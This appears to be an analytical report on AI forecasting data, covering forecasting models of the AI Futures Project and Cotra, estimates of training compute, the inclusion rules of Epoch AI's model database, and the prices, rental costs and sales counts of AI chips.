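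Efficiency, prices and spending can come from maintained datasets. The requirement can't, so Cotra estimated it by analogy with biology. Her highest estimate, which Sevilla, Ho and Heim describe in *AI Forecasting Research Ideas*, is all the computation performed by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. They also report the objection that this leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. Her lowest and highest anchors are more than ten orders of magnitude apart. Even if effective compute grew 15-fold every year, it would take about eight and a half years to grow by ten orders of magnitude, so the requirement affected the answer more than any parameter that datasets can supply.

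The AI Futures Project ties its model to recent measurements of AI rather than to biology. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed to reach that milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list two large problems with this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and people disagree strongly about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate.

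They therefore added coding uplift and company revenue, and they give uplift the most weight. A simple version of the uplift method takes three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus 1:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for the present uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20 for the target. Changing one estimate at a time shows where better data would help most.

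| Estimates | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Target uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 |

The present uplift affects this forecast most, and somebody could measure it today. But the available estimates range from 1.04 to 4. The low estimate comes from a METR study whose pool of volunteers probably left out many people who find AI useful, and the high one comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026), discussing its own survey of AI use, calls such surveys useful because they are cheap, but flawed because respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. A better controlled study of uplift would improve this forecast more than greater precision on chip prices.

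The forecasters assume that revenue grows exponentially with the ECI, and so far it has risen tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess what the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that this method ignores other influences on revenue, such as the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers.

The ECI is modeled as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. The August version sets the line so that the index stands at 161 and grows 15 points a year. While present trends last, the efficiency estimate matters less, because the index rises 15 points a year whether effective compute grows 15 times or 30 times. The estimate matters more if the inputs change. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency somehow kept improving at its old rate, the index would rise about 6 points a year with efficiency growing 3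 times annually, and about 8 points with efficiency growing 6 times.

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave basically the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement probably does justify more confidence, but only a little. The same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. All three methods also use the model's estimate of how fast effective compute is growing.

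The forecasts change substantially when new data arrive. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In November 2026, after an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030.

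### Choosing what to collect

A forecaster gains more from a better series when the forecast is sensitive to the quantity it measures and that quantity is still uncertain. A collector also has to consider how soon the values arrive, what they cost and how easily an interested party could distort them. The count of AI papers on arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before peer review, differs from training compute on nearly all of these criteria.

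| Criterion | AI papers on arXiv | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Low; neither Cotra's model nor the AI Futures Project's has it as an input | High; it is a direct factor in effective compute |
| Present uncertainty | Low, apart from the choice of subject categories | High; outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 3 to 31 |
| Timeliness | The same day, though companies may publish late or never | Often months after a model's release, and nothing for secret models |
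| Cost | A short program | Skilled staff who can piece together partial disclosures |
| Resistance to manipulation | Poor; authors can split one result into several papers | Moderate; developers can hide the figure, but chips and power use leave traces |

Paper counts are more timely and cheaper to collect than other series, which probably explains why so many reports include them. But Douglas and Verstyuk's results show that they are of little use to a forecaster. They found that AI papers and patents had doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled every two. They explain this with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on computing power raised to the power 0.2 and the number of researchers raised to the power 0.8. With the number of researchers fixed, it takes five doublings of computing power to double the output. If a forecaster used this formula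 to estimate computing power from paper counts, a 10% rise in papers, which a change in publishing habits could easily cause, would look like a 60% rise in computing power.

Training compute is worth the effort of estimating. Sevilla and colleagues describe it as very predictive of performance and relatively easy for whoever trains the model to measure, but they complain that even papers in top journals usually leave it out. They suggest building a measuring tool into the standard software for training models, which would reduce both the effort of measuring compute and the uncertainty in the figures.

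The risk of manipulation can grow after a series becomes important. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after initial training. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed using this measure to pace the industry. If a slowdown agreement depended on a number that each developer calculates for itself, each would have a reason to choose a favorable test text.

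### The case against relying on trends

One objection is that inputs may stop predicting capability. Sevilla noted in early 2024 that Google's Gemini Ultra seemed to have used significantly more training compute than GPT-4 for only modest gains. The Anthropic investigation suggests that capability can also speed up without faster growth in compute. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), growth in the company's index went from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. A forecaster who followed only training compute would have had no warning of this acceleration.

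The decomposition can attribute the extra progress to algorithmic efficiency, but that doesn't explain it, because people estimate efficiency from the performance that compute leaves unexplained. The extra progress is still a good reason to collect capability measures alongside inputs, since comparing the two is how forecasters can tell that something has changed.

Another objection is that a proxy can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but, according to Second Thoughts, were still useless for most tasks. Time horizons have a similar problem now. For software tasks that are easy to verify, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon at about 20 times METR's figure, though its author had expected only about 4 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies,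 the horizon is two or three times shorter than METR's. So the same model's horizon may differ by a factor of 40 to 60, depending on how the tasks are chosen.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers, and that company data show a much slower trend. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Redwood, by contrast, didn't see its gap for internal tasks growing quickly. A few months of data from one company can't settle the disagreement, but Naam is right that forecasts about the effects of AI at work need data from actual work.

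The same caution applies to METR's finding about Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR repeated the calculation with other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 times, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9 times.

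More data may also fail to improve judgement. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (December 2025) reported that their new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because they had changed their view of how much AI would speed up research before then. This shift was as large as those caused by most new measurements. People who read the same report can still disagree. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, while AI Futures considers it likely.

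The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark performance suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Those experts could look up the public benchmark charts, so access to data evidently didn't prevent the error. But the example also weakens the case against extrapolation, because continuing the benchmark trends would presumably have made their forecasts more accurate.

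Naam could fairly reply that the institute judged its experts by benchmarks, the proxy in dispute, and that a forecast of slow progress might look more accurate when compared with real work. The way to answer this is to keep a series on real work alongside the benchmark series and compare both with dated forecasts. The objection isn't a reason to go without data, since nobody could have spotted the experts' error without a measurement to compare their forecasts with.

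Some of the recent surprises also came more from missing data than from poor judgement. Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR found at only about 4%. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The acceleration became clear when METR added unreleased models, whose scores outsiders could not see.

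## Training compute and model size

Outsiders can test a model once its developer releases it, but they can't observe its training, so most values in the training-compute series are estimates. The quality of these estimates depends mainly on how much the developer discloses.

### Three related series

Training compute figures usually cover only the final version of a system, as in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, and leave out failed runs and preliminary experiments. The parameter count measures the size of the model. Training-data size is the amount of material the model learns from, usually counted in *tokens* (words or pieces of words) for a language model.

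For an ordinary language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed. Developers choose how to balance parameters and tokens, so compute can rise while the parameter count falls. For example, halving a model's size and training it on four times as much text doubles the compute. The parameter series is still worth keeping, because size largely determines how much memory a model needs and what it costs to run. The data series shows how quickly developers are using up the available text.

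Parameter counts are harder to interpret for *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters in total, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a *dense* model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Mistral Large 4 has 2.6 times as many total parameters as the Llama model, but only about an eighth as many active parameters, which determine the computation per token. A dataset needs a separate column for each count, because confusing the two changes the figure for Mistral Large 4 by a factor of 21.

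According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, the unit for training data size depended on the task: images for an image classifier, words for a language model, timesteps for a game-playing program. Epoch counted each distinct item once, however many times the model went through it. Compute depends on every pass, so multiplying the recorded data size by the number of parameters underestimates compute for any model trained on its data more than once.

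### Counting the operations

The factor of six comes from counting the arithmetic. When a dense language model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two FLOP per parameter. This is the *forward pass*. Training also requires a *backward pass*, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It takes about twice as many operations, because the computer has to trace the error back through the layers and also calculate an adjustment for each parameter. That makes two FLOP forward and four backward:

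training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the number of active parameters. Training Mistral Large 4 therefore takes about an eighth as much compute per token as training Llama 3.1 405B.

The formula is a shortcut for adding up the operations in every layer. Epoch AI's *Estimation* contains the full calculation for the Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models now follow. A forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. The developers trained the model for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying the FLOP per token by the number of tokens, and then by three to include the backward pass, gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

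The shortcut, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, or 38% more. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters that the model looks up, without doing any arithmetic, in tables that turn words into lists of numbers. Such tables hold a small share of the parameters in today's large models, so the shortcut is more accurate for them. It works badly for many image models, which apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture.

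### Counting the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs.

OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for a day. Epoch assumed that training used 16-bit arithmetic, for which a V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and that the chips averaged 30% of that speed. At 86,400 seconds per day, this gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

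A wrong guess about precision can cause a larger error in a compute estimate than a wrong guess about utilisation. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, says it was trained on one V100 for a week but doesn't report the precision or whether training used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. Epoch says that these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

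Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. It trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours and reported utilisation of 38–43%. An H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The table also includes two estimates that Epoch AI made from benchmark scores alone to test that method.

| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
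|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and time | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Benchmark scores, without using this model's known compute | Read from curves fitted to other models | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Benchmark scores, without using any Llama 3 model's known compute | Read from curves fitted to other models | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

The two direct methods differ by about 16%. Some of the chip time may have gone to interrupted work or later stages of training, and the shortcut leaves out some of the arithmetic for relating distant words in a long text. An error of 16% hardly matters in a series that grows several-fold each year, so the estimate is good enough for almost any forecast when a developer discloses the inputs.

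Epoch uses the benchmark method for models without such disclosures. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of scores against training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated, and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

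### Epoch's database and its inclusion rules

Epoch's AI Models database contained over 3,700 models by 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. It includes only models that are reliably documented and have learned from data in an actual experiment. Most analyses use one of three subsets, which can overlap.

| Subset | Rule | What its trend measures |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | Any one of: over 5,000 citations, high training cost, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, historical importance, or the judgement of Epoch's staff | Growth among models that attracted attention |
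| Frontier | Among the 10 largest by training compute at release | Growth of the largest training runs |
| Large-scale | Over 10²³ FLOP | Spread of a fixed amount of compute to more models |

The "top ten at release" rule is the right one for measuring how fast the leading developers are scaling up, because its cutoff rises as their models grow. It doesn't show how many developers could train a model of a given size. Forecasters need a fixed threshold for that. The count above the threshold can keep rising even if the largest training run stops growing, because slower developers can still catch up.

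A growth rate fitted to all models above a fixed threshold will usually understate growth at the frontier. Suppose the models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between a threshold of 10²³ FLOP and the largest training run. If the largest run grows 100-fold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the middle of the range grows only 10-fold, from 10²³·⁵ to 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP.

The notable subset mixes different kinds of models, such as small models with the best result in a specialised field and giant chatbots, so a change in the mix can change the trend line. The cost threshold also changes over time, because Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets it at $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million to train, which would put the threshold near $5 million.

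Epoch AI gives the citation threshold for notable models as 5,000 in its documentation, but still as 1,000 on the database's main page, as in the 2024 guide. Its *Changelog* has three entries from 2024 and 2025, none of which mentions the difference. Anyone comparing the number of notable models in old and new versions of the database should check whether the threshold changed between them.

Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models from that period, compared with 131 from 2010 to 2018, and 215 models of any kind from before 2010. Staff took many of the oldest entries from textbooks and reviews, so hindsight affects the early part of any trend line most.

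Counting only notable models also leaves out many smaller ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that, in May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. The notable subset is therefore a poor basis for questions about all models over that threshold, though it should miss fewer models near the frontier.

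### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's headline estimate, in *Trends in AI* (updated on 5 November 2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate is based on the top five models and has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds to 64-fold to 216-fold growth over three years.

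An analysis of 63 models of all kinds that were in the top ten at release, from 2018 onwards, produced a slightly slower rate. Epoch AI found growth of 4.2 times a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The result was stable when the researchers used the top 5 or top 15 instead. They also separated the growth into its parts:

- the number of chips in a run grew 1.7 times a year
- the length of a run grew 1.5 times a year
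- the speed of each chip grew 1.4 times a year

The growth rates of the three parts multiply to about 3.6 times a year, below the 4.2 for compute itself, because each part is missing values for different models. Among models with all three values, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This part looks the hardest to sustain, since a company can't train a model for years while its competitors release new ones. If run length stopped increasing and the other parts kept growing at the same rates, compute growth would slow from 4.2 to about 2.7 times a year.

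The researchers calculated the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means they drew models at random from the dataset, with repeats, fitted the trend to that sample, and did this 500 times. This shows how much the rate depends on which of the known models are in the sample. It doesn't account for models missing from the dataset, so the real uncertainty about growth since 2025 is wider than the interval of 4 to 6 times.

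### When the best model isn't the largest

OpenAI used to increase training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers train models.

A language model first learns to predict text in a long stage called *pre-training*. *Post-training* covers everything after that, including *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a developer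 could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, this would have required more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage with competitors close behind, so it scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead.

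Forecasters should track the training compute of the best model separately from that of the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold each year. A forecaster who expected the best model to follow the trend in the largest runs would have greatly overestimated its compute.

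Epoch expected the fall to be temporary, because post-training can grow very fast only while it is a small part of the total. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and rises tenfold every four months, one estimate that Epoch mentions, the two are equal after eight months. Another tenfold increase would then require a much larger total budget. Other developers were also using more compute for post-training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's claim that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

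Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to estimate. The model generates many attempts, using about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, and then trains on some of them, using about six more per token. Outsiders rarely know how many tokens the model generated or how many the developer used for training. Chips are also less busy during reinforcement learning than during pre-training. In a study of research spending, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. A collector who applies the usual 40% to a whole run may therefore overestimate its compute.

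In its 2024 guide, Epoch defined training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The current documentation still describes the main figure as a total but lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and it isn't clear whether the total includes it. The ambiguity made little difference when fine-tuning took 1% of the compute, but for a model with a large reinforcement-learning stage, users need to read the entry's notes.

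The definition of training compute excludes much of the compute used to develop and run a model. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 even though the final run was smaller. A developer might also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions one estimate that *inference*, the computation for running a finished model, took 44% of OpenAI's total. Reasoning models use extra inference to work through a problem before answering, which can improve their results with no change in training compute.

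### What missing disclosure does to the series

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk. The list has 33 models and stops around mid-2025. Epoch calls its estimates for nine of them high-precision, and none of those nine is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate. Epoch placed them above the threshold because of their performance and their developers' resources. It couldn't rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold.

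Compute estimates for the same closed model can differ widely. The list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently based on benchmark scores. Epoch's article on GPT-5 puts the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, that would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the listed figure.

Missing values also bias the trend, because some of the developers with the largest runs disclose the least. If seven of the ten largest runs in a year belong to companies that publish nothing, the "top ten" in the dataset will contain the other three and seven smaller runs, and growth will seem to slow when it hasn't.

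Benchmark scores can't supply the missing training compute figures for current models. As methods improve, new models need less compute to reach a given score, so curves based on older models overestimate the compute used to train newer ones. Epoch declined to use benchmark scores to estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excludes reasoning models from this method because their scores depend partly on inference compute. Forecasters also can't use compute estimates derived from benchmark scores to test how well compute predicts benchmark scores.

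As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released that year. None of the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December, is such an estimate. Epoch's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, but this is weaker evidence because the summary's entry for the largest data centre is outdated. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run should now be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no published figure can confirm this.

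GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented closed model of 2026, but even for this model the evidence is limited. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In a summary of training content for EU regulators, OpenAI selected "More than 1 million hours" for both audio and video, a band with no upper limit. Without the model's size or a more precise figure for its training data, the number of operations used in training can't be calculated.

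The one useful number for the hardware method comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called this the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). One sentence in the same article calls them server racks. Each rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so copying that sentence into a dataset would overstate the hardware 72-fold.

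The length of the run is unknown. A Blackwell chip, the type OpenAI used, can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. With 100,000 chips, 60 days at 30% utilisation comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 180 days at 50% comes to about 2 × 10²⁷. Both are below the trend from Grok 4, which would give about 3 × 10²⁷ for September 2026, when Astra came out. Growth may have slowed, another company may have trained something larger, or the assumptions may be wrong. Such an estimate belongs under Epoch's "speculative" label, which has a 31-fold margin in each direction, and is too uncertain to determine which explanation is right.

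Indirect estimates of training compute are better when more details have leaked. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 30–50% utilisation, this gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵. Statements about cost can also help, because dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours. Epoch used Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine.

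In May 2025 Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. That forecast is about to close, and if the largest developers don't publish their compute, the dataset could list only about 10 such models even if the true number is 30.

Collectors can partly work around missing disclosures about individual models by estimating the computing capacity each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five leading developers. A company's capacity sets an upper bound on the compute it could have used for one training run, but the bound is loose because the company also uses the same chips for experiments and for serving customers.

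## The price and quantity of AI hardware

An estimate of a developer's computing capacity starts with the number and speed of its chips, and a forecast also requires their price. But a chip has no single price or speed.

### Purchase, rental and ownership

The price of a single AI chip can vary widely, as Google's TPU v7 shows. Google designs the chip, and the chip company Broadcom has it manufactured and sells it to Google. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each chip costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* reports that Anthropic is buying about 400,000 of the chips for around $10 billion, or $25,000 each, and renting another 600,000 from Google for up to $42 billion, or $70,000 each.

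Forecasters can use the *purchase price* to work out how much speed a dollar of hardware buys, or how many chips a company's revenue represents. The hourly *rental price* determines what a training run costs someone who has no chips. It depends on supply and demand, so it can rise in a shortage even though the chip is the same. The *total cost of ownership* is the purchase price plus servers, networking, buildings, power and staff over the chip's life. A company needs it to decide between building and renting, and a forecaster needs it to judge how many chips a budget can support.

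Electricity is a fairly small part of that total. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $1,000 a year for a chip that cost around $25,000.

The estimated capital cost of a data centre, including buildings and equipment, can be much higher than the cost of its chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100. Amazon's own chips there cost the company perhaps $4,000 each, or about $6,000 for the computing power of one H100. Either the chips are a small part of the total cost, or Epoch assumed a much higher price for them.

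### Price-performance and precision

Our World in Data's chart of GPU price-performance divides a chip's theoretical top speed at 32-bit precision by its purchase price in 2024 dollars. The price excludes the cost of electricity, cooling and infrastructure. The chart adjusts for inflation with the US consumer price index, which tracks what households pay for goods in general. That is the right choice, because adjusting with an index of chip prices would cancel out the fall in price that the chart is meant to measure.

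The 32-bit precision is a bigger problem. The table compares the H100 with the GPU in Nvidia's GB200, a system from the later Blackwell generation. The prices, $25,600 for the H100 and $37,200 for the GB200's GPU, are the midpoints of Epoch's ranges (the H100's range is for 2025). The 32-bit speeds are Nvidia's specifications. The H100's other two speeds are from *Chip Specifications* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry.

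| Precision | H100, trillion FLOP/s | H100, billion FLOP/s per dollar | GB200 GPU, trillion FLOP/s | GB200 GPU, billion FLOP/s per dollar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 2.6 | about 80 | 2.2 | −18% |
| 16-bit | 989 | 39 | 2,500 | 67 | +74% |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 77 | 5,000 | 134 | +74% |

The H100 offers 30 times as many FLOP/s per dollar at 8-bit precision as at 32-bit. For the GB200 the factor is about 60, so the 2023 list's question about Nvidia's most advanced chip in 2025 can't be usefully answered until someone specifies the precision.

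At 32 bits, price-performance seems to have got worse between the two generations. Chip designers have put most of the new silicon into circuits that multiply matrices at 16 bits or fewer, because AI developers use those formats. A 32-bit series mostly misses this improvement, and it also misses the gain when developers switch to shorter numbers. Moving from 16-bit work on an H100 to 8-bit work on a GB200, for example, gives about 3.5 times as many operations per dollar. The Our World in Data chart has no Blackwell chips yet, but adding them would probably make progress appear to stall.

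It is safer to keep a separate series for each precision than to switch precision halfway through one. Lower-precision numbers have larger rounding errors, and developers have had to find ways to keep training accurate despite them, so part of the gain from switching comes from better methods rather than better chips. Epoch's hardware dataset makes separate series possible because it lists the speed at each precision in its own column.

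Specifications can also mislead whoever fills in those columns. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* lists a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs at 180 petaflops (thousand trillion FLOP/s) at 16 bits and 1,440 at 4 bits. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, which explains an increase to only 720. The other doubling comes from *sparsity*, a feature that skips half of the multiplications and works only if developers have set the corresponding numbers to zero. The figure to record is the *dense* one, which excludes sparsity. Nvidia's specifications also include TF32, a format that takes 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying. On an H100, it is about seven times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

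Epoch AI measures price-performance differently, by what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought each quarter. By this measure, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, compared with the 2.5 years that Our World in Data cites. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips became the majority of new spending, so the growth rate depends heavily on the dates a series covers. The 49% rate covers little more than one change of chip generation, so it is a weak basis for a forecast to 2030.

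Even the purchase price is uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, for $100 billion, or an average of $25,000 each. In public listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers cost around $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend. Bulk discounts and the cost of the rest of the server explain part of the gap. Epoch's own estimate of the average price fell from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, a decline that a dataset built from public listings would have missed.

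### Rental prices

Cloud companies publish hourly prices for each type of chip. In 2026, GMI Cloud listed the H100 at $2.00, the H200 (an H100 with more memory) at $2.60, the B200 at $4.00 and the GB200 at $8.00. At $2.00 an hour, renting an H100 continuously for about a year and a half costs as much as buying one without a server.

The GB200 is listed at twice the price of a B200, even though its GPU is only about 10% faster. The listed price may be for a GB200 module, which contains two GPUs. Recording it as the price of one GPU could overstate the price by a factor of two.

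SemiAnalysis also publishes cloud rental prices in *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, which has a page for each chip. The pages include performance tests and use the firm's own estimates of ownership costs. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier version of these tests was meant to express the cost of ownership per million tokens of output, which is closer to what AI users pay for. Anyone who wants a series has to save the pages regularly, as with live leaderboards, and record the length of commitment that each price requires.

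Large developers sign multi-year contracts instead of paying list prices, and outsiders learn the terms only from leaks, analysts or company accounts. The maximum rent in Anthropic's TPU deal works out at $1.60 per chip-hour if the contract runs for five years and $2.66 if it runs for three. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI saved about 30% on all its Nvidia chips because it could credibly threaten to buy TPUs instead. At a 30% discount, the same money buys 43% more computation, a larger gain than a typical year's improvement in price-performance. List prices show the direction of the market and what a university or start-up can afford, but they overstate what the largest training runs cost.

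### Chip counts from company accounts

Epoch maintains a dataset of AI chip sales, although most chipmakers don't disclose how many they sell. For Nvidia, it starts from revenue:

chips sold = revenue from computing products × share of that revenue from one type of chip ÷ average price of that chip

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and its executives' comments to investors give a rough idea of each chip's share. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's figures, which exclude China, were 4 million and 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately, so his second figure corresponds to 3 million GPUs.

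The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's figure to adjust its estimate as well as to check it. When Epoch fixed a programming error in January 2026, the corrected model gave a higher total for H100s and H200s than Nvidia seemed to have sold. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back to almost where it had been.

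To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's top dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's)

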